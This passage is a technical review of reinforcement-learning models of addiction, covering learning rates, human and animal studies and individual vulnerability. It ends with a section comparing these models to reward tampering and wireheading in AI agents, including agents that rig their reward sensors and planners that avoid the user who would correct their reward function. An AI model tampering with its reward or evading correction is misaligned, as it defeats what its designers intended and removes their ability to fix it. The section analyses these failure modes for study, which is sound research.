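Q ← Q + α₋δ if δ is below zero

Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A learner with equal learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors comes to value it at about 0.5. If α₊ is 0.4 and α₋ is 0.2, the value fluctuates around 0.67, because the learner gives positive errors twice the weight. Slow learning from bad outcomes could therefore make a person overrate a drug with mixed effects, even without a floor on the prediction error.

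The softmax rule turns values into choices:

P(A) = e^(βQ(A)) / (e^(βQ(A)) + e^(βQ(B)))

If option A is worth 0.7, option B is worth 0.4 and the inverse temperature β is 3, the chance of choosing A is e^2.1/(e^2.1 + e^1.2), or 71%. A β of 10 would raise that chance to 95%, and a β of 0 would lower it to 50%. Some models add a bonus, called stickiness or perseveration, for whatever the person chose last. If the person last chose B and the bonus adds 0.5 to B's exponent, the chance of choosing A falls from 71% to 60%.

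The likelihood of a set of parameters is the product of the probabilities it gives to the person's actual choices. If one set gives three choices probabilities of 0.71, 0.60 and 0.80, its likelihood is 0.34. A set that gives each choice 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.125, so the first fits better. A computer searches for the set with the highest likelihood. If the series of choices is short, slow, consistent learning may fit it about as well as fast, erratic learning.

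Hierarchical estimation reduces this problem by assuming that each person's parameters come from a group distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the group average. But if patients and controls have separate distributions, it also pulls the two groups' individual estimates apart, so researchers should compare the group averages rather than the individual estimates.

Researchers usually fit several models and compare them with a score that penalizes extra parameters. To check parameter recovery, they simulate choices with known parameters and see whether fitting the model returns the original values. Smith, Taylor and colleagues (*Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, 2022) compared ten models. For the best-scoring model, the correlations between true and recovered parameters ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, and the model predicted 63% of choices among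 three options. But the comparison also selected this model for data simulated with a simpler one, so the extra parameter may not reflect a real process.

### Learning when the rules reverse

In probabilistic reversal learning, one of two pictures is rewarded more often, and then the two swap roles. In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* (2023), Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues reanalysed data from 20 people with cocaine use disorder, 18 with gambling disorder and 18 controls. The correct picture earned a smiling face on 85% of choices and the other on 15%, and the pictures swapped roles after 10 to 15 correct choices.

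Learning rates in the two patient groups did not differ from those of controls. The gambling group was less inclined than controls to repeat a picture regardless of outcome. Compared with the gambling group, cocaine users learned more slowly from rewards, followed their learned values less closely and repeated pictures more.

These four differences are weak evidence because they appeared with 75% intervals but not with 95% intervals. Comparing three groups on five parameters gives 15 intervals, and at the 75% level about four of them might exclude zero even if the groups did not differ.

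Zühlsdorff and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kanen and colleagues in which people with stimulant use disorder repeated choices more than controls, learned more slowly from rewards and learned faster from punishments. In *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder*, Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2021) tested 44 patients and 41 controls on a task that measures learning from reward and punishment separately. They found that patients were impaired in learning from punishment, the opposite of Kanen's result for punishment.

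*Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation* reports a lower learning rate in cocaine users, with no detectable difference in β or stickiness. Its model used a single learning rate for gains and losses, so the lower rate could reflect slower learning from gains, losses, or both. The paper also argues that slow learning does not explain why cocaine users form habits more readily. This is relevant to the earlier worry that poor learning could produce errors in devaluation tests.

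### Exploring unfamiliar options

Smith and colleagues used a task with three buttons, each with a fixed but unknown chance of earning a point. Players had 16 tries in each of 20 games. They needed to explore the buttons early and then keep pressing the best one. Eighty-three people with substance use disorders and 48 controls did the task twice, a year apart.

Users learned more slowly from losses than controls did at both tests. Their learning rate for losses averaged 0.39 at the first test, compared with 0.43 in controls, and 0.35 a year later, compared with 0.39. The second difference was about 0.4 standard deviations after adjustment for age, sex and IQ. In the raw data, users chose the same button again after about 35% of losses at the first test and 41% at the second, compared with 31% and 35% in controls. The original study also found that users learned faster from wins and chose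 more noisily, but these differences persisted only in a secondary analysis.

Learning more slowly from losses is not necessarily worse. The chances were fixed within each game, so one loss on a good button was mostly bad luck. People who learned slowly from losses did not earn fewer points, and people with higher IQs tended to learn more slowly from losses. The users had lower average IQ scores than controls, so lower IQ is unlikely to explain their slow learning.

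### The same people on and off cocaine

*In Cocaine Dependence, Neural Prediction Errors During Loss Avoidance Are Increased* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of 22 men with cocaine use disorder. Each man was scanned once while using cocaine as usual and once after at least 72 hours without it, in random order. The reported statistics imply that the main tests included only 18 of the men.

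Both options in the task lost money, so a positive error meant losing less than expected. Off cocaine, the men had a higher learning rate for positive errors (α₊) but chose the better option less often (63% of trials compared with 74%). In simulations, the higher α₊ was associated with lower earnings. A learner who reacts strongly to one lucky outcome can easily end up choosing the worse option. The learning rate for negative errors did not differ between sessions.

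Single doses of stimulants do not have a consistent effect on learning either. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that cocaine and amphetamine reduced animals' learning from losses but not from wins. *Acute effects of cocaine and cannabis on reversal learning* reports that cocaine improved reversal learning in people.

### Prediction errors in the brain

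Researchers look for prediction errors in the brain by calculating the error on each trial and finding regions whose activity correlates with it. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, so it shows dopamine's effects only indirectly.

Konova and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced neural encoding of utility prediction errors in cocaine addiction*, measured errors in utility, meaning how much a person values a sum given her attitude to risk. Their participants with cocaine addiction had used it for 18 years on average, according to Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System*. They had weaker error signals than controls in the ventral striatum, and the researchers traced this to one part of the signal:

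signal = a × utility received − b × utility expected

In the cocaine group, the weight on the reward received (a) was lower, while the weight on the expected reward (b) was unchanged. If a is 0.7 and b is 1, a fully expected reward worth 1 gives an error signal of −0.3, as if the reward were smaller than expected. An ordinary learner would lower its expectation to 0.7, and the error would disappear. But the players knew the odds and did not have to learn what to expect, so the error could persist.

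Other studies also found weak signals. Mount Sinai, the New York medical centre, describes an EEG experiment in which 50 cocaine users showed an impaired brain response to worse-than-expected outcomes compared with 25 controls. *Temporal difference error prediction signal dysregulation in cocaine dependence*, by Rose, Salmeron and colleagues, used juice as the reward with 14 users and 14 controls. Wang and colleagues list it among the studies that found weaker prediction errors.

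Participants' expectations can affect comparisons between groups. *dACC response to presentation of negative feedback predicts stimulant dependence diagnosis* (Claus and Shane, 2018) compared 48 stimulant-dependent people with 23 others. The dACC, a brain region involved in monitoring mistakes, responded less to negative feedback in the stimulant group, but only when the researchers controlled for how much people expected to be wrong.

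A weak signal may also be temporary. In the crossover study, the striatum responded to smaller-than-expected losses only when the men were off cocaine. The response was then similar to that of 54 men without psychiatric disorders. Wang and colleagues suggest that cocaine hides brief changes in dopamine by keeping dopamine receptors occupied.

Smokers showed the opposite pattern. In *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008) scanned 31 smokers after they had smoked and again after a night without cigarettes. Their striatal response to prediction errors from actual gains and losses was stronger after smoking than after abstaining.

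That study mainly examined how people learn from what might have been. Players invested in a market based on historical prices. If the market rises by 10% and a player has invested 40% of her money, she gains 4% and misses another 6%. The missed gain is a fictive error, which the standard TD rule leaves out. Among 31 nonsmokers, larger missed gains led to larger bets on the next turn. Smokers' bets did not rise with missed gains, whether or not they had just smoked. However, the caudate, part of the striatum, responded to missed gains in every group.

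Chiu and colleagues conclude that smokers' brains calculate the fictive error but don't use it to guide choice. But the two groups differed in their response to the gains they actually made, which reduced the next bet only in nonsmokers. Smokers may therefore respond differently to real gains rather than specifically ignoring missed ones. Either way, a brain signal can be normal without having its normal effect on behaviour.

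### Why money cannot test the drug error

Redish's basic equation changes the reward prediction error only when a drug arrives, so it predicts normal errors for money. Weaker errors for money in people with substance use disorders therefore suggest that something else has changed, but they do not show whether a fully expected dose of cocaine still produces a positive error.

Some extended models predict changes in responses to money. Redish's fading dopamine factor shrinks responses to all rewards, while Dezfouli and colleagues' baseline subtracts the same amount from every prediction error. For example, multiplying errors of 5 and −5 by 0.8 gives 4 and −4, while subtracting 0.9 gives 4.1 and −5.9. Subtraction therefore predicts stronger signals when outcomes are worse than expected. The EEG result fits shrinkage better than subtraction.

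Takahashi and colleagues recorded a similar pattern in rats. After cocaine self-administration, dopamine neurons responded less to an unexpected reward and failed to pause when an expected one was missing. They attribute this to poorer predictions, whereas Konova's group found normal expectations and a weaker response to the reward itself. Neither study measured the prediction error that cocaine itself produces. To do so, researchers would have to give users expected and unexpected doses and compare the responses.

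### Where the findings agree and conflict

| Finding in drug users | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower learning from losses | Smith and colleagues; Lim and colleagues | Zühlsdorff and colleagues found no difference; Kanen and colleagues found faster learning |
| Slower learning from gains | Kanen and colleagues | Smith and colleagues found equal or faster learning; Zühlsdorff and colleagues found no difference |
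| More repetition regardless of outcome | Kanen and colleagues | Zühlsdorff and colleagues and *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation* found no difference from controls |
| Weaker brain errors for money or juice | Konova's group; Rose and colleagues; the EEG study | Wang and colleagues found normal signals off cocaine |

Slow learning from losses and weak prediction-error signals in the brain appear in more than one sample, but neither appears in all of them. This is partly because "loss" means different things across studies. In the three-button game it meant earning no point, while in the crossover study every outcome cost money, so a small loss could be better than expected. The best learning rate also differs between tasks, because several losses in a row are more informative when the correct picture can change than when the odds are fixed. *Biases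 in the Explore–Exploit Tradeoff in Addictions* reports that people with and without alcohol use disorder explored more when they could gain than when they could lose.

The studies also differ in their participants. Cocaine users in the reversal study had used for 3.7 years on average and were abstinent. Zühlsdorff and colleagues contrast them with two samples that had used for about 12 and 14 years, did not have to be abstinent and showed larger differences from controls. In the three-button study, 61% of users had more than one substance use disorder and 52% had a history of major depression, whereas the men in the crossover study had only cocaine use disorder. Medication could also affect the results, since Ersche and colleagues reported in 2011 that a drug acting on dopamine receptors could reduce perseveration in stimulant dependence. The three-button study excluded people whose dose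 had recently changed, but not everyone taking medication.

The choice of model can cause one trait to be mistaken for another. None of the ten models that Smith and colleagues compared included stickiness, the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome, so a player with this tendency could seem slow to learn from losses. Substance users did not stay with a button significantly more after wins, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

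All these models also put gains and losses on a single scale. Liebenow and colleagues describe an alternative that learns them separately and subtracts one value from the other. If a drug reliably brings a pleasure worth 5 and a harm worth 5, an ordinary learner stores a value of zero. The alternative stores both values, so a fault could affect learning about the harm without affecting learning about the pleasure.

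### How stable the parameters are

A parameter that describes a lasting trait should be similar when the same person is tested again. Smith and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences between people are perfectly consistent across tests and near 0 when they are inconsistent. Over a year, it was 0.54 for reward sensitivity, 0.43 for learning from losses, 0.35 for learning from wins, 0.32 for choice consistency and 0.25 for insensitivity to information.

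Fitting errors do not seem to account for all of this instability. With a recovery correlation of 0.91, estimates from two sessions should correlate at about 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83 if people did not change and the model is right. The much lower figure for learning from losses suggests that people changed or that the model does not describe them well. Low stability also makes prediction harder. If people's underlying learning rates correlated at 0.5 with a perfectly measured outcome, estimates with a reliability of 0.43 would correlate with that outcome at only about 0.33.

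Smith and colleagues report that the reliability of fitted parameters in other studies ranges from poor to excellent. Good reliability in one task does not establish it in another, because parameters with the same name can measure different things. In an ordinary Q-learning model with a learning rate of 0.4, a loss always lowers a value of 0.5 to 0.3. In the three-button model, the learning rate controls how much each outcome adds to a running count of wins and losses. With a rate of 0.4 and starting win and loss counts of 0.8 each, the first loss lowers the estimated chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.40. After five wins and five losses, another loss lowers it from 0.50 to only 0.47.

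The meaning of a learning rate also depends on the model's other parameters. *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* adds a forgetting rate, which gives recent outcomes more weight. In a model without forgetting, the same recency effect might appear as a higher learning rate. Researchers could test whether learning rates measure a general trait by giving the same people several tasks and checking whether those who learn fast in one also learn fast in the others.

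### Can a fit predict relapse?

In the year-long study, no parameter predicted the severity of drug problems across all users. But among stimulant users, those who initially learned faster from losses had more severe problems a year later (r = 0.40 after adjustment). This is surprising if slow learning from losses keeps people using drugs. Smith and colleagues speculate that slow learning from losses may also help people get through the unpleasant parts of recovery. The correlation was not significant after a strict correction for 30 tests, and the researchers did not test it in new patients.

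Wang and colleagues say the brain signals they studied predict drug use, but they correlated the signals with the men's current desire for cocaine and past years of use. They did not test whether the signals predicted who would later use more. Other brain measures have been linked to later use. *The Clinical Relevance of Neurocognitive Measures in Addiction* describes a study of 49 cocaine patients in which a weak EEG response to mistakes was associated with more days of use three months later, although it explained only 7% of the variation on its own. The study measured that response during an attention task and did not derive it from a fitted learning model.

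More recent results for other parameters have the same problem. For example, the link between the planning weight w and success in cutting down on drinking comes from a single group of people. A useful clinical test would have to predict outcomes in patients whose data were not used to build it, and do so better than simple measures such as the initial severity of their drug use.

Smith and colleagues set aside data from the second half of their project's participants to check their findings. If stimulant users who learn slowly from losses do better in that group too, theories that attribute addiction to slow learning from losses will have to account for why it helps people recover.

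## Why only a minority become compulsive users

Most models have been fitted to data comparing people who already have a substance use disorder with people who do not, so they cannot explain why most people who try a drug never develop one. In Redish's 2004 model, anyone who keeps taking the drug should eventually become compulsive, because every dose adds to its value. A weaker dopamine surge only delays this. If D is half as large as in the earlier example, the drug's value overtakes a competing reward of 2 after about 840 doses instead of 435.

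*Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* reports that about 17% of people who have tried an illicit drug such as cocaine meet the criteria for a disorder within ten years, though the figure varies by drug. This figure alone does not refute the model, because many of the people who did not develop a disorder may have taken the drug only a few times. Animal experiments are a better test because every animal can have the same access to the drug for the same length of time.

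### Rats with the same access to cocaine

Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues (2004) introduced the three criteria for addiction-prone rats mentioned earlier: breakpoint, persistence when the drug is unavailable, and resistance to shock. According to *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015), roughly one in five animals that learn to take cocaine in such studies become addicted.

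In the 2004 study, the proportion of rats that met all three criteria, about one in five, depends partly on the scoring. A rat met a criterion by scoring in about the top third of the group, so at most about a third of the rats could meet all three. If the criteria were unrelated, only about 4% would have met all three. The result is therefore good evidence that the three behaviours occur together in some rats, but weak evidence that one in five is a natural proportion.

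Belin and colleagues (2008) looked for a trait, present before any drug use, that predicts compulsive use. They measured rats' impulsivity by how often they responded before a signal, then gave them cocaine. The impulsive rats were more likely to keep taking it despite shocks. Rats that were unusually active in a new place learned to take cocaine more readily, but were not more likely to become compulsive users. A trait that makes an animal quicker to start using a drug may therefore have little to do with whether its use becomes compulsive.

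### Stimulating dopamine neurons directly

Cocaine does more than raise dopamine. To isolate the effect of dopamine, Pascoli and colleagues made dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to light, then let the mice press a lever to switch on a laser that made the neurons fire. After 12 days of training and three baseline sessions, every third reward came with a half-second shock. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues later repeated the test with cocaine (*Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum is associated with punishment-resistance compulsive-like*, 2022), and Pascoli, Python and colleagues used dopamine stimulation again (*Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, 2026).

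| Reward | Year | Mice | Persisted despite shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 2015 | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Cocaine | 2015 | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Sugar | 2015 | 13 | 0 |
| Cocaine | 2022 | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Dopamine stimulation | 2026 | 124 | 52 (42%) |

Even when every reward was a burst of dopamine firing, some mice stopped working for it when shocked. The researchers had chosen a shock just strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar, so the sugar result is less informative. The shock was also stronger in the 2026 study (0.25 mA) than in the 2015 study (0.2 mA), which may be one reason fewer mice persisted. The size of the compulsive minority depends partly on the punishment.

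The 2015 paper suggests that direct stimulation may be more addictive than cocaine because cocaine also acts on other systems, including serotonin. In 2021, Li and colleagues from the same laboratory tested this in mice with a serotonin transporter that cocaine could not block. These mice were more likely than ordinary mice to become compulsive cocaine users. Raising serotonin made compulsion less common in mice that stimulated their dopamine neurons. Two drugs that raise dopamine equally could therefore carry different risks, and a model with only a dopamine term cannot represent that difference.

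The 2026 experiment also tested whether some mice got a larger dopamine surge from the stimulation. Sixty-eight mice chose between a short stimulation and a drop of fat solution; 27 preferred the fat, 13 preferred the stimulation and 28 had no clear preference. The stimulation released similar amounts of dopamine in all three groups. But their dopamine responses to the cues differed, and mice with a relatively larger response to the stimulation cue chose the stimulation more often.

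Twenty-nine mice then had at least 500 more trials over a month. With Redish's illustrative settings, 500 doses would add 1.25 to the value of the stimulation, more than its original reward. Yet the dopamine response to the cue did not grow, and the mice's preference did not shift towards the stimulation. This is good evidence that the value does not grow with every dose, although the result might differ for a drug or a stronger stimulation. When the researchers lengthened the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30 in another 27 mice, 14 switched to preferring it, but 6 still preferred the fat.

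### Different starting parameters

If the surge is the same in every animal, the difference could be in how each one learns from it. Piray and colleagues (2010) proposed that this learning depends on dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Their model has a critic, which learns values, and an actor, which uses the critic's prediction errors to strengthen or weaken actions. In a vulnerable learner, the critic learns more slowly from good outcomes than from bad ones.

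Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A critic with learning rates of 0.2 for positive errors and 0.4 for negative ones settles on a value of about 0.33 for the action, below its average reward of 0.5. The average error therefore stays at about +0.17, and an actor that weights all errors equally keeps strengthening the action. If the two rates are reversed, the average error is about −0.17 and the actor weakens the action. Whether a person becomes more or less likely to repeat an action could therefore depend on which learning rate is higher, even without a floor on δ.

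In the model, drugs also disrupt planning and speed up habit learning. Combined with slower learning from good outcomes before drug use, these changes would explain why compulsion takes time to develop and does not develop in everyone. But studies have not consistently found this slower learning in people who use drugs, and studies of current users cannot show how they learned before they started.

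### How feedback enlarges a small difference

The starting difference can be small if drug use feeds back on itself. Suppose the drug's value depends on a person's recent rate of use, u, which lies between 0 and 1:

drug value = 1 + 4u

Each day of use moves u 10% of the way towards 1, and each day without the drug moves it 10% of the way towards 0. The person chooses between the drug and one alternative using the softmax rule with β = 2. The next table gives the chance that she uses the drug on a given day if u starts at 0 and always changes by its average amount.

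| Time | Alternative worth 2.6 | Alternative worth 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 7% |
| After 30 days | 6% | 19% |
| After 60 days | 6% | 82% |
| After 90 days | 6% | 99% |

With the better alternative, the person uses the drug about one day in 16 and stays at that level. With the slightly worse one, her use rises slowly for a month and then becomes almost daily. Raising the drug's starting value from 1 to 1.3 would have the same effect as lowering the alternative's from 2.6 to 2.3, because choice depends only on the difference between the two values.

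In this example, the drug's value falls on days without use, which can keep an occasional user from escalating. Redish's model has no such decline while the drug still works, so it has no stable level of light use.

Chance can have the same effect as a difference in alternatives. Suppose two people each have an alternative worth 2.6. One happens to use the drug on her first three days, which brings her recent rate to 27%. Her chance of using it the next day is 26%, so her use tends to fall. The other uses it on her first four days, which brings her recent rate to 34%. Her chance of using it the next day is 39%, so her use tends to rise, though a few days without the drug could still bring her rate back down.

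### Chance in genetically identical mice

The mouse experiments offer some support for the idea that chance plays a role. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that the mice in one of the laboratory's experiments were genetically identical, but some persisted and others stopped. The researchers suggested that life experiences might have changed how the animals' genes worked. The mice could also have differed in other ways, such as rank within a cage.

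Before punishment began, the two groups were hard to tell apart. In the 2022 experiment, they took cocaine at the same rate and had similar breakpoints. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* also found similar breakpoints in mice that stimulated their dopamine neurons. The 2015 study did find that, by the end of training, the mice that would later persist made more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it. This difference, which looks like impulsivity, was absent in the first sessions, so training may have helped produce it.

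The brain difference also seems to develop late. It involves connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region above the eyes, to the dorsal striatum. Pascoli and colleagues found in 2022 that cocaine training had strengthened the connections to one type of striatal neuron in all the mice they examined before punishment. After punishment, mice that persisted had strong connections to a second type as well, while mice that stopped had lost the earlier strengthening. The researchers examined different mice at each stage because the measurement requires brain slices.

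The mice that persisted also took more cocaine and received more shocks during punishment, which could have strengthened the connections. But *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli, 2018) reports that strengthening the connections in mice that had stopped stimulating their dopamine neurons led to compulsive pressing, and that weakening them in mice that had persisted reduced it.

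These results suggest a feedback loop in which pressing despite a shock strengthens the connection, which makes the next press more likely. The experiments show that the connection affects pressing, but not why the loop starts in some mice and not others. Researchers could test the role of chance by randomly giving some animals an early run of doses and spreading the same number out for the others. If the loop amplifies chance events, more of the animals given the early run should become compulsive.

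### Different surroundings

The alternative in the feedback example could be food, company or a job. The experiment by Lenoir and colleagues (2007), described earlier, shows how much an alternative matters, because rats chose saccharin over cocaine.

Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019) proposed that environments that are hard to learn can also cause addiction. Their simulated agent combines planning with stored values and has limited time and memory. It can choose an action that brings a large immediate reward but leads to many uncertain bad outcomes later. The more complicated these outcomes are, the more experience the agent needs to discover that the action is a poor choice. Stress could make this worse by leaving fewer resources for planning. Two people who learn in the same way could therefore differ in their drug use if one faces more complicated consequences. The model does not require a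 drug to affect dopamine, so it can also apply to gambling.

*Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) argues that models should give more weight to context, including stress, poverty, trauma and what drug use means to a person. It cites experiments in which rats consistently chose contact with another rat over a drug, even after extended use. According to the review, TD models can explain differences between people through parameters such as the learning rate, but they do not explain why one person's craving and control vary over time.

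This criticism is fair for a learner that has only stored values, but the homeostatic and κ models do let motivation vary with bodily state. Manu's claim that TD models cannot explain recovery is less convincing, because an ordinary TD learner lowers a drug's value when the drug stops being rewarding, and the earlier examples suggest it does so too quickly. The review has no simulation of its own and does not specify how trauma or poverty would change an equation. Poverty may lower the value of the alternatives, which in the feedback example is enough to turn occasional use into daily use.

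Differences in surroundings cannot fully explain why only a minority become compulsive users, because laboratory animals with the same cages, food and access to the drug also differ in whether they use it compulsively.

### Different faults in different people

All these accounts assume that compulsive users have the same underlying problem. Redish, Jensen and Johnson rejected this assumption in 2008 and listed ten vulnerabilities in the decision process:

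- a departure from the body's normal balance
- a changed setpoint
- a drug signal that imitates reward
- overvaluation by the planning system
- a faulty search through possible outcomes
- mistaken recognition of situations
- overvaluation by the habit system
- a poor balance between planning and habit
- overly steep discounting
- changed learning rates

Under this framework, two rats could both accept shocks for cocaine, one because it overvalues the drug and the other because its habits resist change. Averaging their data would make each fault look weaker, which could help explain why comparisons between users and controls give inconsistent results. The framework could also reconcile conflicting findings on the prefrontal cortex. Lüscher and colleagues note that compulsive dopamine stimulation in mice involves increased top-down control by the cortex, while much of the evidence on habits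 points to a loss of prefrontal control. Both findings could be right for different animals, although Lüscher and colleagues look for the explanation in the difference between seeking a drug and taking it.

In *A Multilevel Computational Characterization of Endophenotypes in Addiction*, Fiore, Ognibene and colleagues (2018) used a model of circuits linking the cortex and striatum, and a more abstract learning model, to simulate differences between individuals. The simulated individuals varied in both their symptoms and their responses to possible treatments.

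A list of ten faults can explain almost any user after the fact, which is its weakness. If a person can have one or more of them, there are 1,023 possible combinations. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) acknowledge in their reply to commentators, *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, that further work must determine whether the list helps to identify and treat subgroups of patients. They also argue that social influences can act by changing the variables of a decision, so the framework does not exclude a person's surroundings. Redish later added that finding the fault in a particular person would require specially designed tests, because a long history of drug use does not reveal it.

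### Which explanations have been tested in advance

The strongest evidence for starting differences comes from studies that measured animals before they had any drug. Belin and colleagues' study of impulsive rats is the clearest case because it tested whether rats kept taking the drug despite shock. In Groman and colleagues' (2019) methamphetamine experiment, rats with weaker model-free learning later took more of the drug. That study estimated a model's parameters in advance, but it measured intake, which is not the same as compulsive use. Sign-tracking also suggests that animals differ, as does the absence of blocking in a few nicotine rats, although the blocking result has the weaknesses described earlier.

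The dopamine responses in the 2026 study "forecast" preference only in a limited sense, because the researchers recorded them in trained mice after weeks of stimulation, and they could be a result of the preference as well as a cause. A mouse's preference without punishment did not correlate significantly with its later persistence under shock (p = 0.21). Preference under punishment did correlate with persistence, but both measures depend on how a mouse reacts to shock.

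The choice experiments show that an alternative can reduce drug use, but the animals in them had already taken the drug. Testing whether surroundings determine who becomes compulsive would require assigning animals to different surroundings before their first dose. Testing the list of ten vulnerabilities would take more work. Researchers would have to measure several of them in the same drug-free animals, predict which animals will persist under punishment and why, and then check whether correcting a particular fault stops drug use in the animals predicted to have it but not in the others.

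## Addiction models and reward tampering in artificial agents

The experiments in which mice stimulated their own dopamine neurons followed a famous 1954 study by James Olds and Peter Milner, who put electrodes in rats' brains. The rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), by Africa and Ting, traces the term "wireheading" to this experiment. AI researchers use it for agents that manipulate the measurement of their reward. Reward tampering is a broader term for an agent interfering with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task its designers intended.

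An agent can get unearned reward without tampering. The Next Web (2021) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of fluid it uses and pours the fluid down the sink. The article calls this wireheading, but under a stricter definition the robot is only exploiting a badly chosen reward. It would be tampering if it altered the meter that measures the fluid.

### Three accounts of tampering

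Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to change anything it observes, including its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. An ideal planner with unlimited computing power that maximizes reward will set the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It will do this at the latest when it estimates the probability that the box exists to be above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.6, that threshold is about 71%.

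A planner with a fixed goal also uses the box, to make the goal appear achieved. A planner that tries to predict its observations uses it too, because the box can make them predictable. Only a planner that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because the box would hide the world the planner is trying to learn about.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward from the reward the agent observes. (Tom Everitt is an AI researcher, not the neuroscientist Barry Everitt.) A corruption function converts the true reward into the observed reward, and can differ from state to state. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

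The robot cannot discover the error from its rewards alone. For every world in which the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, there is another in which the reverse is true and the robot observes the same rewards. Therefore, without some limit on how rewards can be corrupted, every strategy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst possible strategy's.

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. If at most q states give false readings, observing the reward from more than 2q states is enough, because most of the readings will be correct. A drinker who judges her drinking only while drunk is like an agent that learns about a state's reward only while in that state, and she could do better by also judging it on sober mornings.

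*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. Suppose an agent earns reward for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. It tampers with the reward function if it changes the settings so that rocks also earn reward, and with the function's input if it tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera. The paper lists pleasure-giving drugs as an example of the first kind and virtual reality as an example of the second.

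Their remedy for tampering with the reward function is a planner that evaluates possible futures with its current reward function. If that function rewards only diamonds, a future in which rocks are also rewarded scores no higher for having more rocks. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* makes a similar argument using things a person currently values, such as health and human relations. It adds that the planner needs an accurate model of the world, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself. Tampering with the input needs a separate remedy, such as basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds rather than on the camera image.

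### Where the addiction models fit

| Model | What the drug or situation changes | Nearest form of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Redish | The learning update | None with the floor on δ; inflated reward without it |
| Keramati and colleagues | The internal level and the setpoint | Tampering with the input and the function, respectively |
| Zhang and colleagues | A cue's pull at the moment of choice | A temporary change in the reward function, but only in part |
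| Latent causes | The situation the learner infers | None |

In all three accounts of tampering, the reward is faulty and the agent learns or plans correctly from it. In Redish's model, the reward can be accurate, and the fault lies in the update. An inflated reward could imitate his floor on the prediction error only if it were always a little higher than the learner expected, however high that expectation had become. The 2017 account rules this out unless the learner's own estimates count as part of the state of the world.

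Cocaine fits better in the homeostatic model, where reward depends on an internal level that each infusion raises directly. If that level normally tracks something the body needs, the drug tampers with the input to the reward function. A rise in the setpoint changes the reward function itself, but it is a side effect of drug use that an agent has no reason to seek. Suppose the level is 100, the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, and the setpoint rises from 100 to 110. The drive rises by 100, and a dose that closes the gap lowers it by the same amount, so a planner that counted both changes would gain nothing.

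The factor κ acts like a brief change in the reward function, but it raises "wanting" without raising the reward the animal receives. It most closely resembles what Everitt and colleagues (2019) call time-inconsistency, in which a planner that uses its present reward function may reverse its plans when that function changes. Some planners foresee the change and protect their present function, while others plan as if it would never change. Someone who avoids her dealer's street because she knows what she will want there resembles the planners that foresee the change. However, such planners also resist correction. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, an agent that starts with the wrong reward function avoids the user who would correct that function.

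Latent-cause models of addiction have no counterpart in reward tampering because their rewards and observations are accurate. The learner attributes the unrewarded trials to a new situation, so the old values survive. An artificial agent could have this fault without tampering with anything. If its designers corrected a bad habit only in a test environment, the agent might treat the test as a separate situation and keep the habit elsewhere.

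### Four agents and one drug

A small example with four agents illustrates the differences. On each trial, an agent either does a task worth 1 or takes a "drug" whose true worth is 0, and then the trial ends. There is no discounting. Two agents are learners with a learning rate of 0.1. They already value the task at 1 and the drug at 0, and they occasionally try the drug. The other two are planners that know how everything works.

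For the inflated-reward learner and both planners, the first dose changes the reward function so that every dose registers as a reward of 2. For the floor learner, a dose registers as a reward of 0, but the prediction error it produces is always at least 0.025.

| Agent | When it comes to prefer the drug | If each dose then also costs 1.5 | If the drug then stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated-reward learner | After 7 doses | Prefers the task again after 11 more doses | Prefers the task again after 7 more doses |
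| Floor learner | After 401 doses | Goes on preferring the drug | Prefers the task again after 3 more doses, if it has had 500 |
| Planner that maximizes future observed reward | Before the first dose | Switches to the task at once | Switches to the task at once |
| Planner that uses its present reward function | Never, unless a dose changes that function | Does the task | Does the task |

Redish's model differs from tampering most clearly in the cost column. A designer could deter the agents that respond to inflated reward by adding a large enough penalty for taking the drug, but this would not deter the floor learner, which ignores any penalty that arrives with the dose.

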